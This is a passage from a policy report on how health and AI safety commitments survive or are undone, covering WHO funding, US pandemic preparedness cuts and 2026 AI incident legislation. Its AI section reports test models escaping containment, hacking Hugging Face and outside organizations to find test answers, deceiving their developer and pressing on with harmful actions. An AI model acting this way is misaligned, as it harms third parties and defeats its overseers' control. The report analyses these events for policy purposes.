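WHO depended too much on voluntary contributions, most of which donors restricted to particular purposes. Membership fees covered only 16 percent of its 2020–2021 budget, according to WHO. In 2025, it forecast a $317 million shortfall in salaries, larger than its overall funding gap of $210 million, mainly because so much of its money was restricted (WHO).

WHO members raised their fees by 20 percent in 2025. This helps because fees come from many countries and WHO can spend them on core staff. China now pays the most in fees, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that its voluntary giving remained low in 2025. A new organization would be safer if fees paid for its permanent staff from the start and it had a reserve large enough to replace its biggest donor's contributions for a year or two.

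#### Technical networks

A network can outlast a member's departure if several countries can do each essential job. The flu network meets this condition better than WHO's emergency programmes, which rely on central staff and money. Duplication costs more, but it also protects the network against war or an accident at one laboratory.

Contracts with companies could make a network even more durable. Under a 2011 scheme for pandemic flu, vaccine makers that receive virus samples sign contracts promising WHO some of their future output. A company's contract continues even if its home government leaves WHO, which is a good argument for the contracts that developing countries want in the new annex. But a government can still ban exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

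#### Benefits lost on leaving

When Argentina left WHO, it lost its influence over global health rules but kept its access to cheap vaccines through PAHO's fund, so leaving was fairly painless. If the fund had required WHO membership, the government would have had more to lose, but so would Argentine patients, who didn't make the decision.

Withholding outbreak data is even worse, because a country that learns of a virus late is more likely to spread it to everyone else. Votes, senior posts and contracts for national laboratories are better benefits to reserve for members, though the American case suggests that a determined government will give them up.

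#### Easy exit

Some treaty lawyers argue that an exit clause attracts more members, because governments are more willing to make commitments they can later leave. WHO's history partly supports this. The United States insisted on a right to leave before it joined and then stayed for almost eight decades, but the other 193 members joined without that right.

The Pandemic Agreement lets countries withdraw, and it lets them claim many exemptions, called reservations, when they join. It has no penalties and expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. The United States still abandoned the negotiations in January 2025. The easy terms may have won over less hostile governments, but nobody can tell how many until ratification begins. A reasonable compromise is to let countries leave, with enough notice and reserves for the organization to adjust.

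### What this means for AI agreements

International promises about AI are weaker than any of these. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. It created no legal duties. Governments issued further declarations at later summits, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the one issued in Paris in February 2025. A government can stop taking part without formally withdrawing, by not signing the next declaration.

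The network of AI safety institutes, formed in November 2024, works more like the flu laboratories. Government testers from about ten members compare methods and run joint exercises. The United States stayed in after the change of president, and the network later dropped "safety" from its name to emphasize measurement. Technical work seems to have been easier to continue than a shared political position. But most of the leading developers are American, so other countries' testers can't easily replace US cooperation the way one flu laboratory can cover for another.

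Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
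- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. A simple count of signatures is again a weak measure, since 60 signatures without those two countries would miss most of the companies building the strongest models.

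Burnham also plans to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is risky because if the talks stall, as the pathogen annex has, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. Britain could instead legislate now for incident reports and independent checks, and adjust the details to match a later agreement.

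The Compact will also need a permanent host, because the G20 has no permanent staff and its presidency moves to another country every year. The Pandemic Fund also began as a G20 project, but the World Bank ran it, and it had its own board and money. The network of AI institutes could do the Compact's technical work if its members agreed to pay for a small secretariat before Britain's presidency ended.

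## Which measures would have preserved US pandemic preparedness

The United States left WHO publicly, after a year's notice. At home, it lost important parts of its pandemic preparedness between 2023 and 2026 without repealing the underlying laws. Congress let some emergency powers lapse, and the executive branch left an office without staff and cancelled or withheld money that Congress had already approved.

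### Six losses

| Loss | Date | Size | Who decided | How it died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers in the lapsed preparedness act | September 2025 and January 2026 | Seven provisions, later revived | Congress | Lapse |
| White House pandemic office | January to June 2025 | 15 to 20 staff | The president | Loss of staff, non-enforcement |
| COVID-era health grants | March 2025 | About $11 billion | Health department (HHS) | Loss of money |
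| mRNA vaccine projects | May and August 2025 | Nearly $600 million, then nearly $500 million | HHS | Loss of money |
| Medical research funds | February to June 2025 | $8 billion below the usual pace | HHS | Loss of money, mostly temporary |
| Health grants to four states | February 2026 | $600 million | HHS | Loss of money, blocked in court |

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022 to coordinate the agencies that respond to outbreaks. It opened in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). Goodman reported in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that the office once had about 20 staff and held regular meetings on bird flu until President Trump took office. By the end of June 2025 all its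 staff had left, although the law still required the White House to maintain the office, as Think Global Health pointed out.

In July 2026, during several outbreaks, the White House put one official on loan from HHS, Sara Brenner, in charge of the office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* quotes a former official who called this "an army of one".

The largest loss came on March 24, 2025, when HHS ended about $11 billion in grants, mostly to state and local health departments. Its only reason was that the pandemic was over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) shows that this reason was weak, because three of the five laws behind the grants also covered other coronaviruses that might cause a pandemic, and a fourth paid for a lasting public health workforce. In 2023 Congress had cancelled about $27 billion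 in uncommitted pandemic-era money but left existing grants alone.

Only those who sued got relief from the cancellations. In May 2025, *Memorandum and Order*, by federal judge Mary McElroy in Rhode Island, blocked the cancellations for the states in her case. A month later, Judge Christopher Cooper in Washington protected some of the grants of four local governments, which had been expecting another $32.7 million. Neither case was over by late summer 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Termination of Public Health Grants* records a request in September 2026 to pause the states' case while the Supreme Court considered whether to hear a different case. The final loss will probably be well below $11 billion.

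In 2025, two HHS decisions ended work on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus and which developers can redesign quickly. In May, HHS revoked a contract for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August, it announced the end of 22 projects at BARDA, its office for developing medical countermeasures. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) shows that the August list included proposals without a contract and listed Moderna's bird flu work again. The roughly $500 million total for the August projects may therefore overlap with the value of the May contract, and it includes money that companies had not yet secured.

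The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended more than 1,800 research grants between February and June 2025. The Juneau Independent reported that NIH committed $8 billion less over those months than in the same period of earlier years, a drop of more than a third. Only part of this research concerned pandemics. NIH caught up by the end of September, partly by paying for several years of some grants at once, which left money for fewer new ones.

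In February 2026 HHS moved to cancel $600 million in grants to California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota, all led by Democrats. A judge temporarily blocked the cuts the day after the states sued (Schoenbaum, 2026, *Judge temporarily blocks HHS from rescinding public health grants*). HHS said the grants did not reflect its priorities. But 107 health departments across the country had received one of the grants, for infrastructure, and Minnesota officials told CIDRAP that only the four states were losing it (*CDC funding cuts to 4 states in limbo after judge's ruling*).

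### The Impoundment Control Act

Congress has had a law against withholding money since 1974. It passed the Impoundment Control Act after President Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. The Act works as follows:

1. A president who wants to delay spending must tell Congress. Disagreeing with the programme is not a good enough reason.
2. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress to pass a rescission, and can hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it.
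3. If Congress doesn't agree, the president must release the money.
4. GAO checks what the president has done, and can sue if the money stays frozen.

The rescission procedure can work as Congress intended, as it did in July 2025, when Congress approved about $9 billion in cancellations, mostly of foreign aid. But it also makes cuts easier, because a rescission needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while the spending bill that provided the money usually needed 60 votes.

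The Act has worked less well when presidents have ignored it. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Recent GAO Decisions Demonstrate the Limits of Impoundment* recounts GAO's finding that the first Trump administration broke the law in 2019 by withholding military aid to Ukraine. In August 2025, GAO found that HHS had violated the Act by withholding NIH funds. These findings do not bind the executive, and GAO sued only once in the Act's first fifty years, in 1975.

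The administration has also used pocket rescissions, in which it asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during the 45-day hold. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* concludes that the Act does not allow this. The administration argues that it may withhold money for the full 45 days even if the money expires in that time. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let it withhold foreign aid this way while a lawsuit continued.

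On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, the administration used another pocket rescission, this time on about $800 million from 11 accounts. Some lawmakers in both parties called the tactic illegal, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026). A critical analysis from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, notes that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on its merits.

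However, the Supreme Court was provisionally open to the argument that private groups can't sue to enforce the spending laws. If the justices adopt it, enforcement could depend largely on whether GAO is willing to sue. Money that never expires would be safer, because a president could delay spending it but could not cancel it by waiting for a deadline to pass.

### California's emergency stock

In May 2006, with bird flu spreading abroad, *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006), from the California Governor's Budget, proposed $400 million for health emergencies. The state eventually spent more than $200 million and acquired 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and three mobile hospitals, but it later lost these supplies.

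Five years later, California had a $26 billion deficit. Ending storage and maintenance of the medical stock saved about $5.8 million a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California’s loss of COVID-19 medical supplies*. That annual saving was less than 3 percent of what the stock had cost to set up. The mobile hospitals accounted for $1.7 million of it.

Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican governor, started the programme and Jerry Brown, a Democrat, ended it, but legislators of both parties agreed to stop maintaining the hospitals. Bonnie Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the Assembly, warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011) that the hospitals would be "as good as useless" without upkeep. The state gave away the ventilators and distributed other supplies to hospitals and local agencies. A later bill to spend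 $2 million on the mobile hospitals passed the Assembly but went no further, one of its authors recalled in CalMatters' *California needs to make critical investments now in emergency preparedness*.

When COVID-19 arrived, California released 21 million masks from its stockpile, some of them past their expiry date. KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu* reports that the state then passed a law requiring hospitals to keep three months' worth of protective equipment. The law spreads the cost among hospitals, which would still have supplies if the state cut its own stockpile to save money. Campaigners also proposed a tax on incomes above $5 million, dedicated to pandemic work. They gathered more than a million signatures, but the effort collapsed after one of its main backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud.

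The state might have saved the stock by buying less and setting aside money for upkeep at the start. At $5.8 million a year, upkeep from 2006 to 2020 would have cost about $81 million, although legislators might have taken that money in 2011. The masks would also have needed replacing. If $50 million worth of masks lasted five years, replacements would have added about $10 million a year, more than the upkeep that legislators cut.

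### Would the usual protections have helped?

The table gives estimates of what six protections would have done. "Protected money" means money that needed no further vote. "Had it" means the protection was already in place, at least in substance, and did not stop the loss.

| Loss | Protected money | Removal protection | Trigger | Permanent authority | Reporting duty | Joint party ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
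| Emergency powers | No difference | No difference | Prevented | Prevented | No difference | Had it |
| White House office | No difference | No difference | Delayed | Had it | No difference | Had it |
| COVID-era grants | Had it | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Had it |
| mRNA projects | No difference | Delayed | No difference | Had it | No difference | Had it |
| NIH funds | Delayed | No difference | No difference | Had it | Had it | Had it |
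| Grants to four states | No difference | No difference | Delayed | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| California's stock | Delayed | No difference | Delayed | No difference | No difference | Had it |

Only the lapse in Congress was clearly preventable with these tools. Congress could have made the provisions permanent, or had them renew automatically until it voted to end them. Leaders of both parties had agreed on a renewal by December 2024, but it still failed.

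The White House office is harder to judge. Its statute was permanent and grew out of a bill by a Democrat and a Republican, but no law can make a president seek advice. Congress could have required the office's duties and budget to move to another agency if the office went 90 days without a director. That agency would have kept some of the work going, though with less influence over other departments.

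Joint ownership by both parties did not protect the mRNA projects because one party changed its position. Trump's first administration had backed mRNA vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, but his second administration ended the newer projects. A BARDA director protected from removal might have resisted for a while, but the health secretary could probably have overruled the director. Trump v. Slaughter has since made such protection very uncertain.

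Spreading grants around the country did not protect the four states either. HHS could single them out, so health departments elsewhere had less reason to oppose it. This would have been harder if the statute had set each state's share by formula and made payment due automatically on a fixed date. HHS could still have refused to pay, so the table lists this measure as a delay.

California legislators already knew what would happen to the hospitals, so another report would probably have made no difference. A budget trigger could have restored upkeep once tax revenue recovered. The Hoover Institution asks why the state didn't rebuild the stock when it had plenty of money again, and a trigger would at least have forced the state to make that decision earlier.

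#### Congress or the executive?

The executive branch caused five of the six federal losses, but most of the usual protections guard against neglect by Congress. Trust funds and permanent authority do little when officials refuse to spend the money or fill the posts.

Reformers still need protection against Congress, but since 2025 they have needed it more urgently against the executive. Congress cancelled $27 billion in 2023, about two and a half times the size of the grant cancellations in March 2025, but it did so in an open vote and spared work already under way. It also took money from the Prevention and Public Health Fund. Yet the yearly funding vote sometimes protected preparedness from the president. The White House proposed cutting the federal Hospital Preparedness Program, KFF Health News reported, but Congress funded it for 2026.

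#### What would restrain the executive

The courts helped more in practice than any of the six protections, and their rulings relied on what Congress had written. Judges McElroy and Cooper both noted that Congress had reviewed its pandemic spending in 2023 and left these grants in place. But *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) points out that spending laws often give the executive broad discretion and escape judicial review.

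There is also a dispute about which court can hear these cases. In August 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that ordinary federal trial courts can't order payment under cancelled grants. Claims for that money belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money later but usually can't keep a programme running in the meantime. The *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) in the four states' case shows the effect. Judge Manish Shah protected the states' funding while the case continued, but refused to order payment under any grant that HHS had already ended.

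The law is still unsettled. In August 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction in another grant dispute, according to Harris County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Entry of a Briefing Schedule* (2026). Congress could settle much of the law by listing the permitted reasons for ending a grant, requiring 60 days' notice and letting recipients sue in an ordinary federal court. The notice period would let a health department sue before the money stops. These rules would also make it slower to end a failing grant, so the permitted reasons should include poor performance and fraud.

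### Were some of the cuts justified?

HHS had reasonable grounds to review the COVID-era grants, since the emergency had ended and Congress had decided that billions of dollars were no longer necessary. But HHS sent recipients a standard letter instead of assessing the grants one by one, and some of the money was paying for laboratories and disease tracking that would be useful in any outbreak.

The case against the mRNA projects was weaker. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the vaccines fail to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu (ABC News, *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding*, 2025). Their protection against infection does fade, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death from COVID-19. Speed is also especially valuable against a new virus, and many health officials thought the decision would slow the response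 to the next pandemic (Edwards, *RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects*, 2025). Supporting several types of vaccine would have justified shifting some of the money, but not ruling out new mRNA projects.

The White House says its national security, homeland security and domestic policy councils now share the pandemic office's work. This arrangement could be sensible, since a separate office is not essential, but there are signs that it is working poorly. A 2025 executive order set deadlines of up to 180 days for new rules on risky pathogen research. NOTUS found the rules still unfinished a year later, and a former official blamed staff turnover.

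California's experience gives the best support for some cuts. Thompson's *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals* reported that the state spent nearly $200 million during the pandemic on alternate care sites that helped little in its worst surge. Existing hospitals could expand much more than planners expected, which weakens the case for keeping every spare bed. Hospitals did use tents from the old mobile units, however, and some nearly doubled their emergency space with them, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California*. The state later cut its budget for protective equipment by a third, but in late 2024 it still had 101 million masks, 26 million more than its own guideline required.

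### How far to trust these answers

The "had it" entries are the most reliable because they describe protections that existed and did not prevent the loss. Those protections may still have helped, since the loss might have come sooner without them. The "delayed" entries are guesses about how officials would have reacted. For example, a president who could not cancel a grant might instead have dismissed the staff who paid it.

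Five of the losses also came from one administration in little more than a year, so they are not independent tests. The same protections might work well under a president who accepted GAO's findings. Looking only at losses leaves out what survived, such as the funding for BARDA and the national stockpile, which some of the protections may have helped preserve.

Keeping a programme does not guarantee that it will work in an emergency. The federal government kept its stock of ventilators, but the maintenance contract lapsed in 2019. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 of the machines were unavailable when hospitals needed them.

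## What the AI incidents of 2026 produced, and how each measure could be undone

Many of the pandemic measures that the United States lost had begun as statutes. The federal response to the AI incidents of 2026 consisted mainly of presidential orders, existing export powers and promises from companies, which are all easier to reverse than statutes. State and EU laws impose the stronger duties, and California, New York and the EU had passed theirs before the incidents became public.

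### What the companies disclosed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Some of the usual safeguards were turned off during the test. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without identifying the source, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026). OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), added that the models had compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

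The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that three of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, starting in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the breach.

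### A warning shot or a testing error?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". It argued that capable AI agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person directed. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

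Anthropic at first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault was more in the test set-up than in the models' behaviour. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. A machine-written entry in an international incident database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments.

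A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two problems with the models themselves. The models seemed to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one carried on. The testing error is therefore a better explanation of how Anthropic's models reached real systems than of why some of them kept going. It explains OpenAI's incident less well, because the models there got past controls meant to contain them.

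People also drew different political lessons. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations argued that the incidents justified binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought they showed the need for open collaboration and wider access to AI for defenders. President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Before the incidents, supporters of a law had not agreed on an explanation of the cause, and by September each camp had its own.

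### What Washington did

The first federal measures of 2026 responded to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, and came before the July disclosures. The White House abruptly postponed a draft order in late May, then issued a nearly identical one on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified testing process to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order says its testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs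 Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives August 1 as the deadline for the scheme. On August 3, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that officials had a draft for companies to review.

Less than two weeks after ruling out licences in the order, the administration blocked a model anyway. SiliconANGLE reports that officials imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because they feared foreign adversaries would use it to attack American companies and infrastructure. They lifted the controls by the end of June. Export controls are the strongest power the government used in 2026, but they can't replace a safety law. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and they would not stop a company from running a dangerous test in the United States.

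The main federal response to the July incidents was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on September 29. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan for self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The commitment's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

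On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would answer to the president and his chief of staff. The September text had no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

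| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

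The controls directly address what happened in July. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited anything.

A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and announcing an audit without carrying it out could count as deception. However, the administration that negotiated the promises would effectively decide whether to enforce them, because the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and, since Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss him at will.

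### Duties to report incidents

State and EU laws already require some developers to report serious incidents. The main terms differ as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models above the compute threshold | Large developers of such models | Providers of models that pose systemic risk |
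| What counts | Injury or death after a loss of control or the theft of a model, catastrophic harm, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Broadly the same events | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
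| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

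Illinois has adopted a reporting duty as well, so the repeal of one state's law would not leave developers free of such duties everywhere.

A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would risk a penalty of at most $1 million for one violation in California, compared with $300 million in the EU.

California's law probably didn't require either company to report the July breaches. Most of its categories of reportable incident depend on death or injury, and neither company described any. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The best argument for a report is that OpenAI's models deceived the company to escape its controls, but the law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of catastrophic harm. Whether the EU's reporting duty applied is also uncertain, because it mainly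 covers models on the European market and OpenAI's prototype was never for sale.

The deadlines also start too late to catch some failures. OpenAI found that one of its teams had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. If the company had been required to report near misses within 15 days, someone might have investigated in June, a month before the breach of Hugging Face. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it no reason to look for one. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, until a rival's disclosure led the company to search its records.

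No report under these laws seems to have become public by early December 2026. Companies may still have filed some, because California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. In their July announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic described contacting affected organizations but didn't mention a report to a regulator. Most public information about the incidents comes from the companies. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of OpenAI's models, but they depended on the company for access.

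### The 2023 order and the safety institute

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require such reports every quarter, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before repealing one. Biden's separate national security policy on AI lasted longer, until Trump rescinded it by memorandum in June 2026 (*Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework*, 2026).

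The US AI Safety Institute partly survived a change of administration. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before release. The new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the department told it to focus on national security risks and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. It went on testing models under voluntary agreements.

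CAISI probably survived because it already had staff, belonged to an agency with its own budget, and did work that both companies and security officials wanted. The 2023 reporting duty had no such supporters. But survival did not guarantee CAISI a leading role. The June 2026 order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify for testing. The order does not name CAISI and only requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

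### Who could end each measure

| Measure | Who could end it | By what act | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | The president | A new order | The same day |
| Voluntary testing | The president, or any developer for its own models | Cancelling the scheme, or not submitting a model | Immediately |
| Export controls on a model | The administration | Lifting the restriction | Within weeks, as in June |
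| Joint Commitment | Any signatory for itself, or the president | Ceasing to comply, or no longer asking | Immediately |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | An announcement | The same day |
| CAISI | The commerce secretary, or Congress | Reorganizing it, or cutting its funding | Days for the secretary, or the next spending law |
| State reporting laws | The state's legislature, Congress or a court | Repeal, preemption or a ruling | Usually months |
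| EU reporting duty | The European Parliament and member states | Amending the AI Act after a Commission proposal | Months to years |

Not enforcing a measure could be faster than these formal routes. A state attorney general can decline to bring cases, and the European Commission can decline to impose fines. An EU developer could also leave the voluntary code, which would remove the code's reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days but not the legal duty to report.

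The week before Trump announced the Joint Commitment, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying about cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" Either government could make the channel useless by not answering.

The state laws face more pressure than their position in the table suggests. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these maximums down to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links the June order to a December 2025 executive order on preempting state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court and encourage Congress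 to override it, but it can't repeal the law itself.

California's law also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Even a guidance document can qualify. Accepting one would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but it would also make California's reporting depend on a document that a federal agency could withdraw in a day. The state would then have to notice the change and restore its own rules.

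## Drafting an AI incident law that lasts

A federal statute could turn the companies' promises into duties that no president could cancel with an announcement. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Five proposals matter most here:

- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that three Republicans and three Democrats released in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group.
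- The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that the same six members introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.
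- A bill to create an AI Safety Board, which opponents blocked in September.

Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Most sponsors will probably have to start again in January, in a House with a Democratic majority.

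### The proposals compared

The FRONTIER column is based on the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with the known changes from November noted. The SAFE and MONITOR columns are mostly based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and a dash marks a point missing from that comparison.

| | Great American draft | FRONTIER | SAFE draft | MONITOR |
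|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Three from each party | July: three from each party. November: Trahan, without Obernolte | Two Democrats, one Republican | A Democrat |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers | Fees that cover only the cost of registering developers | – | – |
| Agency and leader | CAISI, under a director the commerce secretary appoints | A new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary appoints | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
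| Emergency power | None in the sponsors' summary | The secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary can halt a dangerous model | The government must approve a model before release |
| What counts as an incident | No actual harm needed, but a model deceiving its developer doesn't count | Theft of a model, loss of control, catastrophic harm, or some cases of deception | – | – |
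| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Reports required, deadline – | – |
| Review or expiry | Preemption ends after three years | Yearly review of the rules, no expiry date | – | – |
| Start | No general date in the summary | Most duties within a year | Emergency power almost at once, most duties after 18 months | – |
| State laws | Displaces laws aimed at developing AI models | July: displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incidents. November: stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

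The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office provides the details of the first draft, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* provides the draft's definition of an incident.

Funding is the weakest part of the two bills with published details. One would authorize $100 million a year, but Congress would still have to vote to appropriate the money. That bill also lets the agency charge fees, which is a more promising source of funding if the agency can spend them without another vote. The July FRONTIER text appropriates no money. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules and leaves the cost to the Commerce Department's ordinary budget.

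The agency's leadership is hardly better protected. Under both bills, the commerce secretary would choose the head of the agency without Senate confirmation. Congress can still require that safeguard after Trump v. Slaughter.

FRONTIER defines incidents better than California's law does. It counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's July breach. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so Anthropic could have argued that its models were following instructions in a badly configured test. FRONTIER's 72-hour deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, as the deadlines in existing laws do.

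An AI Safety Board that only investigated and published its findings would be more likely to stay independent than a regulator in the Commerce Department.

### How preemption could leave no law at all

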